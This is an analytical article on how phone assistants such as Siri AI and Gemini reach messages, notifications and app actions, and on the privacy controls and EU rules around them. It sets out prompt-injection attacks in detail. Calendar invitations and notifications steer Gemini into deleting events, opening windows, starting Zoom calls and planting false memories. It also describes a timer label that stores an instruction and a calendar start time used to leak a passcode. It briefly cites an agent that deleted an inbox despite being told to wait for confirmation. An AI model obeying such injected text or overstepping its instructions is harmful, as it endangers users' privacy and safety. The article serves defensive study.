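Signal, the encrypted messaging app, is about the clearest case of an app that offers an assistant nothing. It doesn't support Gemini's feature for connecting apps, so users can't connect it and Gemini can't read its messages directly. But Gemini can read notifications, and Signal's notifications can contain the sender's name and the message.

When EFF examined this before Siri AI came out, Gemini could not access notifications by default. A user could grant access through a connection called Utilities, which let Gemini read, summarise and reply to notifications, including those from WhatsApp and Signal. In its more recent account, as anoni.net describes it, EFF names a connection called Device Assistance, which appears to do the same thing. Setting a timer also requires this connection, so EFF thinks most people already have it on.

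The access is therefore optional only in a weak sense. Someone who wants to set a timer by voice has to accept a setting that also lets the assistant read incoming messages. If they later turn the setting off to protect their Signal messages, they lose voice timers too. Google could fix this by separating message access from features like timers, and EFF has asked it to let people turn off notification reading and screen context for individual apps.

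An app can withhold text from the assistant by leaving it out of the notification. EFF suggests that people who use encrypted apps consider revoking notification access or limiting what each app's notifications show. A notification that reads "New message" gives very little information to either the assistant or the user, so many people will prefer the full text.

On iPhones, Siri can read notifications aloud on some headphones and in cars if the user turns on Announce Notifications. Apple Intelligence can also summarise them, using models that Apple says run on the phone. A developer can attach an entity to a notification so that the user can reply to the message or tick off the reminder just announced. As with the screen, the entity adds to the information Siri has.

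### The system orchestrator

The system orchestrator combines the index, the screen and the actions that apps declare, and it can also draw on web knowledge, according to VKTR's *Apple Pushes AI Deeper Into the OS at WWDC 2026*.

Apple gives an example in which a friend's text about a potluck is on the screen. The user asks Siri what to bring, talks over some ideas, and then has Siri add a recipe to the Notes app. Roughly, the errand goes like this:

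1. Siri reads the text message from the screen.
2. The model suggests dishes, perhaps with information from the web.
3. The user picks one.
4. Siri runs an action that writes the recipe into Notes.

Only the fourth step needs a declared action, so it is the only one that has to pass the risk evaluation in iOS. The assistant could just as easily have started by searching the index for every message that mentions the potluck. Apple has published little about how the orchestrator decides which source to consult, or whether anything stops it from consulting more than a request needs.

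In the Apple forum thread *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, a developer asked for guardrails on what Siri may say about an app's content. The reply suggested confirmations and rules about unlocking the phone. Those checks run before an intent, so they don't help much when Siri takes its answer from the screen.

### A switch for each app

EFF proposed a different control: a device-level permission for the system's own AI, like the one phones already require before an app learns the user's location. EFF wanted users to have an easy-to-understand setting that bars the AI from a given app, even if some features stop working. Its main concern was encrypted messaging, and its broader position is that AI built into the system should never access encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in.

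Apple's earlier controls were much weaker. heise online's *Siri learns from apps* describes an iOS 18 setting called "Learn from this app". Once the user had activated Siri or Apple Intelligence, it was on for every installed app, including banking and health apps. Apple had documented the setting poorly, and alarmed posts about it spread online.

iOS 27 brought more access and a new set of switches. At launch, users opted in to Siri AI by joining a waitlist in Settings, according to Ahmed (2026), in *How Much Of Your Personal Data*. Other AI features needed no such step. The security researcher Will Dormann (2026) found that upgrading turned Apple Intelligence features back on for people who had disabled them, and that the single switch for turning them all off had gone.

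Klosowski (2026) explains in EFF's *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* that Siri AI merges with Spotlight once a user enables it, so pulling down on the screen to look for an app now opens Siri as well. To limit what Siri could find, a user had to turn off "Show Content in Search" separately for each app. That setting didn't cover on-screen awareness, which in September neither users nor developers could block for a particular app.

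Apple fixed much of this on October 26 with iOS 27.2, which added a list called Excluded Apps to Siri's settings. Klosowski (2026) writes in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* that the update met one of EFF's demands. If a user excludes Signal, Siri AI can't access its content or answer questions about a Signal screen. If a user excludes Messages, Siri AI can no longer read messages aloud or send replies.

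In the formula, the list removes both $I_i$ and $V_i$, and the Messages example suggests that it removes declared actions too. Neither platform has anything closer to complete mediation for reading. The list works because the user can name an app without knowing the routes into it. Apple doesn't say whether the list also covers announced notifications.

It has limits, some of them deliberate:

- Every app starts off the list. A user who has never heard of the setting gets no protection from it.
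- The choice belongs to the user. The password manager's developer can recommend exclusion but, as far as Apple has described the setting, can't impose it.
- It covers one phone. If someone else in a Signal group hasn't excluded Signal, that person's Siri can read the same conversation.
- It's all or nothing for each app. Someone who wants Siri to find Lisa's noodle recipe has to leave the whole mailbox open, including messages from the bank and the clinic.

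Still, an ordinary person can exclude five or six sensitive apps in a minute, and doing so would greatly reduce the unneeded access the assistant has during every task. Android has nothing comparable yet. Its list of connected apps is opt-in, which EFF likes, but notification access and screen access each have a single switch for the whole phone.

### The platforms' reply

Apple responds to worries about all this reading by saying that the data stays under the user's control. Siri AI keeps the index on the phone and uses models there where it can. It sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's privacy-protecting cloud servers. The phone won't connect to one of these servers unless Apple has publicly logged its software for inspection, and the user can export a report of the requests sent there over the past 15 minutes or seven days, according to Cult of Mac.

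The second part of the reply is that the user initiates the reading. Apple's 2024 documentation, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Preparing for Upcoming Siri Onscreen Awareness Feature* (2024), describes Siri retrieving on-screen content when a user asks about it or wants to act on it. Ahmed, who sees no reason to panic, adds that Siri often shows where it is looking, such as in messages or email.

These protections are substantial, since a company that kept a copy of everyone's messages on ordinary servers would expose them to its employees, hackers and courts. But nothing on the screen shows whether a particular request went to the cloud, and an Apple product manager confirmed in *Apple Intelligence Management*, another forum thread, that organisations can't restrict Apple Intelligence to features that run on the device. EFF wants an on-device-only mode, which Samsung offers for its own AI features.

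Google gave a weaker reply when EFF asked what happens to notifications that Gemini reads, writing that it "builds technical data protections that safeguard user data". EFF took this to mean that no technical limit stopped Google from accessing the text. Gemini also saved conversations by default, and Google still stored them for 72 hours when the history was off.

An assistant can keep data private from the company without being limited in what it can reach, and the reverse is also possible. An assistant that ran in an ordinary data centre but received only Lisa's one email would expose that email to the company, but could misuse nothing else. If it ran entirely on the phone with the whole index open, it would expose nothing to the company but could misuse anything in the index. The on-device-only mode EFF demands would improve privacy from the company without changing the assistant's reach.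 EFF's other demand, excluding an app, would reduce that reach and probably keep the app's content off the servers too.

Waiting for the user's request does more to limit the assistant, because it stops the assistant from reading unprompted. But it limits when the assistant reads far more than how much. Answering a short question like "What should I bring on Saturday?" may take a search through years of messages.

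### How something the assistant only read can leave the phone

Suppose a user who is running late asks Siri to text a colleague to explain why. Siri searches the index for the morning's plans and finds an email from a fertility clinic. The model writes, "Sorry, I'm at the fertility clinic until ten", and passes the sentence to the messaging app's declared action for sending a message.

The colleague has learned something the user would never have chosen to share, even though the call is valid, nobody has attacked the phone, and Apple has kept its privacy promises.

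Only a user who reads the confirmation would catch the clause about the clinic. The messaging app's developer can ask for confirmation of every message but can't tell that this one contains a medical fact from somebody's mailbox.

Even an action without a free text field can reveal something the assistant has read. A calendar event's start time, chosen to the minute within the next two years, can take $730 \times 1440 = 1{,}051{,}200$ values, more than the million possible six-digit passcodes. An attacker who controlled the model and could see the user's shared calendar could therefore learn a passcode the assistant had read from the start time of a single event.

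## Can outside content steer the declared actions?

Outside content can steer any function that a deceived model is free to call. In 2025, researchers used calendar invitations and chat messages to make Google's live Gemini service delete events, open smart-home windows and join a video call. Gemini did nearly all of this with functions that Google had given it. The evidence for AppFunctions is one laboratory study, and there is almost none for Siri AI.

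### Changing an input or changing the action

A hidden instruction can change the inputs of the action the user asked for, which Apple calls data poisoning. It can also make a different action run, which Apple calls action poisoning.

If the user wants the call $(a, x)$, input poisoning changes it to $(a, x')$ and action poisoning changes it to $(a', x')$. Both calls are still in $C$, the set of calls the framework allows, as long as some app declares $a'$ and the new inputs have the right type. The framework therefore won't block either one unless something checks the particular call.

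Suppose a patient asks the assistant to cancel Thursday's appointment at the clinic. Limiting the assistant to the functions this task needs would keep an attacker from making it email the patient's records, because canceling an appointment doesn't require an email function. But the attacker could still make it cancel Friday's surgery, which uses the same function with a different appointment number, so something has to check the number. The simplest check is to show the patient which appointment the assistant is about to cancel.

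It looks impractical for software to do this by accepting only values that the user typed or spoke. In *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, Ahn and Lee (2026) examined the correct solutions to the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that covers office work, Slack, travel and banking. Of 81 sensitive inputs, such as recipients, amounts and account numbers, 44 (54%) appeared in the data available to the agent but not in the user's request. In one task, for example, the user wants the same participants as in an earlier meeting, so the names are in the calendar. The rule would interfere with 13 of the 33 tasks that had sensitive inputs. With a narrower definition of "sensitive", 25 of 57 inputs (44%) were in the available data but not in the request. These counts only compare text, so they don't prove where an agent would actually get a value.

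### How a timer can store an instruction

The brewing timer in Apple's imaginary tea app can help an attacker because the model fills in its text label. An attack could go like this:

1. The user asks Siri for something that involves reading a stranger's text.
2. A hidden instruction leads the model to set a timer and put the attacker's text in the label.
3. Hours later, the user asks which timers are running.
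4. The app returns the label, and the model reads the attacker's text as part of a new request.

Setting a timer is harmless in itself, so a rule based only on the action would allow step 2. Step 4 is harder to catch because, in the new conversation, the assistant has read only the user's own timers. A defence that marks mail and web pages as untrusted would miss the timer's label unless it also recorded where the label came from.

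The risk evaluation in iOS could require confirmation when Siri has just read a stranger's post but not when the user only wants a four-minute timer, though Apple doesn't say it works this way.

The same thing could happen with any pair of functions where one stores free text and the other returns it, such as those for notes, tasks and calendar events. A developer can prevent this within the framework by letting the assistant add tasks but not list them, though Siri might still read the stored text in the personal index or on the screen.

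### What an invitation made Gemini do

Apple's timer example is hypothetical, but in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked a real assistant. They tested Gemini's website, its phone app and Google Assistant, which at the time ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro. The attacker needs only the victim's email address and the ability to send an invitation or email, or to share a document. The researchers ran all their tests on their own accounts.

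In most of the demonstrations, the attacker sends a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. Google Calendar may add the event before the victim responds, depending on their settings. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events, a calendar agent (a helper program with its own tools) fetches them and passes the titles to the main model. Gemini then follows the instruction, often only after the victim's next ordinary reply.

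Google had anticipated part of this attack. Only the main model could start another agent, and each agent's working text stayed private. But the main model had to receive the calendar agent's answer, which included the event title. The attack got around the rule against one agent triggering another by delaying the harmful step until a later turn.

The researchers describe 14 scenarios in five classes:

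| Class | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Offensive speech, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation that persists between conversations |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows, switching on a boiler, controlling lights |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video of the user through Zoom, leaking meeting titles, leaking email subjects, spreading a worm |

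They newly demonstrated 11 of the 14 attacks. They argued that these would extend to phishing and the worm, and for disinformation they relied on earlier work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

All six scenarios in the last class depended on one general function that opens links. Opening a link can reveal the phone's rough location, start a download, launch an app such as Zoom, or send out stolen text in the address. A developer reviewing a list of functions might easily worry about "delete event" and overlook "open a link", though opening links did more damage here.

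### How likely is "very likely"?

The researchers rated ten of the 14 scenarios as high risk or worse. They give the share as 73%, probably because they counted the Zoom attack twice, once by invitation and once by email. The rating combines the harm an attack could do with a likelihood score, which is the average of six marks from 0 to 3:

$$L = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} s_i.$$

The marks cover the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target and preparation time, and how much the victim has to do. Most of the attacks score $(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2)/6 = 2.5$, and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". The score therefore measures how easy an attack is, not how many people will try it or how often Gemini will comply. The researchers don't report how many attempts each attack took.

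They also estimated the risk if Google adopted a set of defences they recommend, assuming that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, advanced AI expertise, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The score falls to $7/6 \approx 1.17$, just under the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". One more point on any of the six marks would move the most harmful attacks from medium risk back to high. Nobody built and attacked the defended system, so this estimate is a forecast.

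One recommended defence runs the same request twice, with and without the outside content, and compares the actions. If they differ, the assistant asks the user. This should work well when someone asks for the day's events, since no event title should cause a window to open. It would work less well for the noodle recipe, because Lisa's email is supposed to determine what goes on the shopping list.

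### Google's first repairs

The researchers reported their findings to Google on February 22, 2025. On June 26, Google sent them a statement describing stronger confirmations for risky operations, stricter handling of web addresses and a classifier that filters out malicious instructions. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held, but gave no numbers. It called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had sent videos of them.

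In its June 2025 post, Google wrote that deleting a calendar event "may trigger" a request for confirmation, so an attack might still delete a random event from someone's calendar without the user being asked to confirm.

### A second route through notifications

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes what Or Yair, one of the three researchers, found when he later looked for a way past the repairs. On Android, Gemini could read notifications aloud, and it treated text inside them as instructions. Anyone who could make a notification appear, through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram or an ordinary text message, could instruct Gemini. The victim didn't have to install anything.

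The simplest attack changed only what Gemini said. A message from the attacker could make Gemini announce a fake message from someone the victim trusted, such as a manager asking for documents. The attacker didn't need to know a contact's name, because Gemini could take a real one from the other notifications. People often use this feature while driving, when they can't easily check the screen.

Making Gemini act was harder. Google had blocked the postponed instructions from the earlier study, and Gemini refused them every time Yair tried. It would open a window if the user asked it to, or if Gemini asked first and the user said yes. Yair inferred from this that a check compared the user's reply with Gemini's previous message.

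In Yair's new attack, the user heard a harmless question and said yes, but the conversation record used for the check showed consent to something else. Yair used this to make Gemini open windows, start a Zoom call with the victim's camera on, store a false name for the victim in its long-term memory, and schedule a task to read the victim's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. Memory belongs to the Google account, so the false name would follow the victim to other devices. This resembles Apple's timer example, with the account's memory in place of the label.

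SafeBreach reported the attack on August 17, 2025, less than two months after Google's statement about its first repairs. Yair worked by trial and error from outside, apparently without the computing power or inside knowledge that the earlier forecast assumed. This is some evidence against the forecast, though Google may not have adopted the same set of defences.

Google confirmed on November 14, 2025, that an improved classifier stopped the attacks, and SafeBreach published them on June 3, 2026. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the technique outside the research, and TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* also found no reported exploitation. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who acted on a faked message might never learn where it came from.

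### The limits on chaining and the classifier fix

Google's two rounds of repairs worked at different points. The first limited what could happen after Gemini read outside text. Text from one tool couldn't immediately start an unrelated one, postponed instructions no longer worked, and Gemini refused web addresses it didn't recognise as safe. An attacker who knew all these rules would still have to find a gap in them.

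Yair found gaps in two of these limits, the checks on user consent and web addresses. The limit on chaining seems to have held better, since the attacker still needed a reply from the user before Gemini would open a window. These structural limits may not have consisted entirely of ordinary code. Google hasn't published how the consent check worked, but a check that judges whether a "yes" makes sense may well have relied on a model.

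The November fix catches the malicious notification before it can influence Gemini. It ran on Google's servers, so users didn't have to update an app. SafeBreach doesn't mention any change to the consent check, so the gap there may remain. If it does, an attacker could still exploit it with a new kind of message that gets past the classifier. Fixing the check would also protect against messages the classifier misses.

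The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further, arguing in Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) that nobody can block these attacks as a class. Gavish concedes something similar for Google, saying injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". If they are right, even a very good classifier only reduces the number of successful attacks, and the damage from each one depends on which functions the assistant can call.

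According to The Hacker News, users can also block this route by disconnecting Utilities or revoking the Google app's permission to read notifications. Either change keeps Gemini from reading notifications, so their contents can't steer it.

### What produced each harm, and what would have stopped it

Sorting the outcomes by cause tests the makers' case more fairly than counting successful attacks. The entries in the last two columns are inferences from how the attacks worked, because nobody reran the attacks with each defence in turn.

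| Outcome | What produced it | Would a shorter list have stopped it? | Would enforced confirmation have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse, spam, phishing links, faked messages | Gemini's words, with no action | No | No |
| Deleted or added calendar events | A permitted function | Yes, if Gemini could only read the calendar | Yes |
| Opened windows, a boiler or lights switched on | A permitted function | Yes, at the cost of voice control at home | Yes |
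| Pages opened to locate the user, download a file or leak data | A permitted function for opening links | Yes, without that function | Mostly, if the user noticed the strange address |
| Zoom call in the first study | The same function | Yes | Yes |
| Zoom call in the second study | The same function and a flaw in its address check | Yes | Yes, if Gemini asked before Zoom opened |
| False memory, daily reading of messages | Permitted functions and a flawed consent check | Yes | Yes, if the user saw the real question |

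A better filter would have stopped the attack in every row, because each attack starts with the model reading a stranger's text. This is the best argument for filters, and a filter is the only one of the three defences that helps in the first row. But a filter has to recognise the attack, while removing the function for opening windows works even against an attack nobody has thought of yet.

Of the cases here, the Zoom call in the second study is closest to an ordinary software bug. Gemini checked whether the first web address was safe, then, without checking again, followed a redirect to a link that opened Zoom. Yair set this up with a local server on the test phone, and SafeBreach notes that its own website never redirected anyone to Zoom. Google could fix this with ordinary code that checks the final destination. The Zoom app could also ask before joining a call with the camera on, whichever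 program opened the link.

Screen control caused none of these harms. Gemini could not operate other apps through their screens until 2026, after both sets of attacks. The evidence about attacks on screen control comes from research agents like those that Deivasigamani and colleagues steered with text elsewhere on the phone. Google says it is building new safeguards against prompt injection into Android for when Gemini takes action. It also plans to show in the privacy settings which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used, which would at least help a victim find out what happened.

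The table has two kinds of shorter list. Google could remove the link function from Gemini for everyone. Or the assistant could hold only the functions the current request needs, which for "What's on my calendar?" is one function that reads events. The second kind would have stopped every harmful action in the first study with almost no loss to the user. It would have done less against Yair's second attack, in which the user appeared to say yes to opening the window, because software that worked out the task from the whole conversation would have counted opening the window as part of it.

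An enforced confirmation also has to run outside the conversation. If the model itself asks for confirmation, an attacker who controls the model's words also controls what the user thinks they are approving. On a screen, a dialog that the operating system draws from the actual call would prevent this. For a driver using only voice, the system would need to read the same text aloud in full.

### What the attacks mean for AppFunctions

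Neither Gemini study tested AppFunctions, since Gemini's functions for the calendar, the home and notifications are Google's own. The results are still relevant to AppFunctions, because in both cases a model picks the function and fills in the inputs after reading text from both the user and other people. Android's check on the caller doesn't stop other people's text from steering the model, because Gemini is an approved caller whoever prompted the call.

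Ahn and Lee tested an AppFunctions call directly, though on a modified version of Android in an emulator. An agent read content from one app and could then send a message through a function in a test app they wrote. The content was designed to redirect the message to the attacker's target. With a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and no extra check, all ten attacks put the attacker's message into the test app.

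They then labelled the outside content as untrusted, much as Apple recommends. The label stopped the most obvious attack in all ten trials. Four rephrased versions got through in 10, 10, 3 and 5 out of ten trials, so a test that used only the obvious attack would have overstated how well the label works.

Leading commercial models did much better. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini never chose the attacker's target in a total of 256 trials. Ahn and Lee ran the open and commercial models on different sets of attacks, so this isn't a controlled comparison. With about 50 trials per model, seeing no failures is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to roughly 6%. Ahn and Lee also didn't adapt their attacks to each model, whereas Yair spent time learning how Gemini's defences responded.

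Model size doesn't explain everything either. Qwen2.5-14B, twice the size of the model in the main test, chose the attacker's target in 6 of 20 trials in one setup and in all 45 trials with rephrased attacks. Some apparent successes in resisting the attack were only failures to produce a usable call. Llama-3.2-1B never chose the attacker's target, but the system couldn't read its output in any of its 20 trials.

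Ahn and Lee also tried a check based on which apps the agent had recently read. It stopped all ten attacks on the Qwen model, but it also blocked all ten harmless messages that followed the same outside content. Android's standard framework has no such check.

The weakness in Android's caller check for AppFunctions is fairly well established. How often Gemini would make such a call is much less certain. Gemini's connection to outside developers' functions was still mostly closed during these tests, so outsiders had little opportunity to attack the actual connection.

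### What about Siri AI?

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of whether hidden instructions can steer Siri AI, which Apple released in September 2026. The closest test is RSAC's attack on Apple's earlier on-device model, but that attack didn't involve Siri choosing actions.

Apple's design should help, because iOS evaluates the risk of an action after Siri's model has chosen it. An instruction hidden in an invitation might lead Siri to choose "delete photo" without the photo being deleted. But in Apple's own example of action poisoning, the model ends up opening a web page with private text in its address, much as Nassi and colleagues leaked meeting titles from Gemini. Apple doesn't say whether Siri would ask before opening such a page.

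Nassi and colleagues warn about software that automatically runs a model on incoming data, such as Apple Intelligence's notification summaries. An attacker could exploit it without triggering an action or waiting for the user to ask anything. The researchers didn't test this, and a misleading summary is usually less harmful than an attacker opening a window.

A researcher could run a useful test of Siri AI fairly easily by sending invitations and messages to their own phone. Ahn and Lee's method would work well here because it counts separately how often the model chose the attacker's action and how often that action took effect. If Siri often chose the attacker's action and iOS nearly always stopped it, Apple's boundary would be providing real protection. If Siri rarely chose it, the test would reveal a good deal about Apple's model but very little about the boundary.

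## Can the boundary hold without trust in the assistant?

Parts of the boundary work equally well whether or not the assistant can be trusted. If an attacker controlled the output of the assistant's model, iOS would still limit the assistant to declared actions and ask the user before risky ones. Protection against anything else the attacker could do, such as reading mail or, on some Android phones, tapping through apps, depends on trust in the assistant.

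An assistant's own app usually talks to its maker's servers, so the assistant may also be able to send data out through a channel that no intent framework controls. For example, it could read a mailbox and pass the contents on without calling any declared action. This matters less when the phone's maker also supplies the assistant, but in 2026 European regulators pressed Apple and Google to give rival assistants the kind of access that Siri and Gemini have.

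### Why Apple withheld Siri AI from European iPhones

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platform companies to let competitors use, free of charge, the same operating system features that their own services use. A company may add protections for the system's integrity if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. If Apple offers Siri AI on iPhones in the EU, it therefore has to let rival assistants read data and take actions on equivalent terms.

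Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) announced on June 8 that iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 would launch without Siri AI in the EU, with no date for adding it. Siri AI would still be available there on Macs and Apple's Vision headset, whose operating systems the Commission has not designated under the DMA. Apple objected to other assistants getting the same access as Siri AI, but it evidently accepted the risks of Siri AI itself.

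According to Apple, regulators wanted it to let any AI system send messages, make purchases and act in any app without the user's ongoing control. Apple (2026) had made the argument at greater length in a May filing on the Commission's draft rules for Android, which don't bind Apple. The filing covers two dangers that need different defences:

- An assistant may be dishonest. Its developer could collect messages, contacts and screen contents to profile users, and even the list of apps on a phone can identify a person.
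- An honest assistant may be deceived. Apple cites a March 2026 study in which all 13 leading models tested fell for instructions hidden in ordinary emails, documents and code. It also cites an agent called OpenClaw, which deleted the inbox of a director at Meta despite an instruction to wait for confirmation.

Apple proposed a Trusted System Agent that would sit between rival assistants and the phone. Apple hasn't published its design, but the May filing describes what seems to be the same idea, an "AI-native trusted OS agent". A rival assistant wouldn't read the user's data or control apps itself. It would send requests to Apple's agent, which would carry out authorised operations and protect the user against malicious or accidental harm. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU before phasing in this access over 18 months.

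The Commission refused. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* says that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching products in the EU, and that the law only requires equivalent access for others, subject to the user's consent. In the Commission's account, Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply and instead asked for an exemption of 18 months or more, which the Commission considered unlawful and likely to entrench Apple while the market was still forming. In June, Il Sole 24 Ore quoted Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier calling the decision "Apple's and Apple's alone".

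The two accounts are compatible, since Apple could have had a design for an intermediary that, in the Commission's view, didn't give rivals equivalent access soon enough. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a June 30 video call between Apple's Tim Cook and the Commission's Henna Virkkunen didn't settle the matter. The Commission's answer was online by August 18, when *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) contrasted it with Apple's version.

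### What Apple's argument implies about App Intents

If the checks around App Intents were enough for any caller, Apple could let rival assistants call declared actions and have iOS check each call. Deleting a photo would bring up the same confirmation whichever assistant made the call. Apple's refusal to allow this suggests that it doesn't consider those checks sufficient by themselves.

Apple's case is strongest on reading user data. A rival that could search the personal index would receive the user's messages, and iOS couldn't control what happened to them on the rival's servers. In its filing, Apple objects that this would violate the principle of least privilege. Siri AI doesn't meet that standard either, since it can search years of messages to answer one short question. Apple justifies this by arguing that a platform's owner has an incentive to be a careful steward and that users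 expect it to be.

That argument is reasonable for dishonest assistants but much weaker for deceived ones, because Siri's model reads the same emails from strangers that a rival's would. Apple's incentives may lead it to fix flaws quickly, but they don't stop a hidden instruction from working the first time. The filing's evidence about injections therefore supports strict limits on every assistant, including Apple's own.

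The Trusted System Agent would help against dishonest assistants if it returned only what a request needed. But if the agent is a model, it has to interpret a rival's request, which is untrusted text. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in a study of three coding agents, where a model that monitored permissions read text controlled by the agent it was monitoring. The paper judges defences by three old criteria for a security monitor: nothing can bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and people can verify that it works. Rules written in a prompt meet none of these criteria.

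Their experiments also produced a case much like the cancel button in the clinic's app. When an agent's file tool blocked a write, the agent could still write the file through the command line, because only the file tool had the check.

### Android has to open by August 2027

The Commission has gone further with Google. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes a binding decision on 11 Android features that rival assistants must be able to use. It names AppFunctions and Computer Control, and it also covers the screen, sensor data and the on-device store of app data that Google's services search. The main dates are:

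- January 27, 2026: the Commission opens the proceedings.
- April 27, 2026: it publishes draft measures for comment.
- July 16, 2026: it adopts the final decision.
- February 1, 2027: Google must publish draft terms for certifying assistants.
- May 1, 2027: Google must publish the final terms and start accepting applications, each of which it has to decide within four weeks.
- August 1, 2027: the last date for nearly all the measures, which Google must include in Android 18. One voice activation feature has until August 2028.

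Google objected from the start, with its competition counsel, Clare Kelly, saying in January that Android was already open by design and that further rules would compromise privacy, security and innovation. MLex reported that a Commission official, Wezembeek, called the security objections a "non-argument" because the DMA lets companies take the steps needed to protect systems and users. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, called the draft well targeted because these features determine whether a rival assistant can work properly.

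The final decision made some concessions on security. Google may restrict five of the features, including AppFunctions, screen automation and central access to app data, to assistants that meet objective standards of privacy, security and integrity. Independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes the safeguards as robust.

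The Commission had strong reasons to open as much as it could, so the restriction suggests that a list of typed functions is not safe for every program to call. If it were, there would be no need to certify the programs that call it. Both the Commission and Apple accept that someone must vouch for an assistant, though they disagree about who.

Certification should work fairly well against dishonest developers, who would have to identify themselves and submit to review, but it will do less about deception. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, quotes one condition, that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and points out that this gives regulators nothing to test. An assistant certified in May could also be running on a different model by August. Google can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could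 cause severe and immediate harm to users, but that evidence usually comes after something has gone wrong.

The analysis also finds a conflict with the Commission's earlier decision on connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. In that decision, the Commission held that a platform can't justify restrictions merely by arguing that third parties are not the platform and "therefore cannot be trusted". Apple could reasonably ask why Google may now screen assistants for qualities that come close to trustworthiness.

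For app developers, the decision extends Android's existing imbalance to more assistants. Rival assistants may use the functions that an app and its user have chosen to offer, but for screen automation the Commission mentions only the user's consent. In 2027, several assistants may therefore be able to press the cancel button of the clinic that declares no functions, while today only the preinstalled one can.

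### Authority for one task at a time

The alternative to vouching for assistants is to limit the damage a bad one can do, for example by granting authority for a single task and withdrawing it afterwards. Android's sessions are a step in this direction, but an assistant can call functions without opening one.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), work mostly from the Chinese company Tencent, proposes a much stricter version. Before a task starts, the system receives a manifest, a structured list of the documents the agent may read, the places it may write to, the websites it may contact and the steps that need a person's approval. The system then builds an environment containing only those operations. For the noodle recipe, the manifest might allow one mail search and additions to one shopping list. An attacker who took over the model couldn't send an email, because the environment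 would contain no function for sending one.

In AgenticOS the agent submits the manifest, but the security analysis assumes that manifests, policies and approvals come from a trusted management system. A company's IT department can run such a system, but a phone's owner has nobody to check whether "read all mail" is a reasonable permission to request for a recipe task.

Even a perfect manifest would leave two problems. A deceived assistant could still cancel the wrong appointment, and it could combine permitted steps in harmful ways. AgenticOS gives the example of fetching data, summarising it, saving the summary and uploading it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues therefore add labels that record where data came from.

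AgenticOS is a design that nobody has built or attacked, so it has no attack success rate, count of completed tasks or measured delay. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues expect each operation to be slower than an ordinary system call because it may pass through several protected layers. Existing software would also need changes to run inside the environment.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and lets ordinary code decide where labelled data may go. Each value $x$ gets two labels: $S(x)$, the sources it came from, and $R(x)$, the people allowed to read it. When a program computes a new value $y$ from $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the labels combine:

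$$S(y) = S(x_1) \cup \dots \cup S(x_k), \qquad R(y) = R(x_1) \cap \dots \cap R(x_k).$$

The new value keeps the sources of all the values it was made from, and only people who could read all of those values may read it. To protect the user, an action's sensitive input, such as a recipient or an appointment number, may come only from approved sources, and an outgoing message may go only to people in its $R$.

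The second rule would have stopped the message about the fertility clinic, in which Siri told a colleague why the user was late. The user's request concerns the colleague, so both of them may read it. The clinic's email has only the user in its $R$. A sentence based on the request and the email therefore has only the user in its $R$, and the code stops the message before it goes out. The code could then ask the user, "This message uses an email from your clinic. Send it anyway?"

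If a calendar event's start time depended on a passcode, the passcode's labels would also carry over to the start time. A filter that looks for suspicious text would miss this leak.

These labels and rules fail if a single model reads everything at once. Code can't tell which input influenced a word of the output, so the only safe assumption is that all of them did. After the assistant has read one stranger's email, everything it produces carries the stranger's label, and the rules block nearly every useful action. Labels need a system that separates reading data from deciding what to do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found no such separation in the four personal agents it tested, which all put trusted and untrusted data into the same context.

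### CaMeL and the noodle recipe

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built CaMeL, a system with that separation. A planning model receives the user's request and the available functions, but never the contents of an email or a web page. It writes a short program, and ordinary code runs the program and checks the labels. A second model reads untrusted text when the program needs something from it, but can't call any functions.

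For the recipe in Lisa's email, the program might look like this:

```python
mails = search_mail("noodle recipe")
lisa = find_contact("Lisa").email
mail = first(m for m in mails if m.sender == lisa)
items = extract(mail.body, "ingredients", list[str])
for item in items:
    add_to_list("Shopping", item)
```

The errand then runs as follows:

1. The planner writes the whole program before anyone opens the mailbox.
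2. The search returns Lisa's message and the stranger's "Lisa noodle recipe" email. The code labels both as mail, with their senders.
3. The third line discards the stranger's email, because its address doesn't match Lisa's entry in the user's contacts.
4. The second model reads Lisa's message and returns a list of ingredients, which keep the label "mail from Lisa".
5. Before each addition, the code checks the rule for the shopping list. The list is private, so text from mail may go there.

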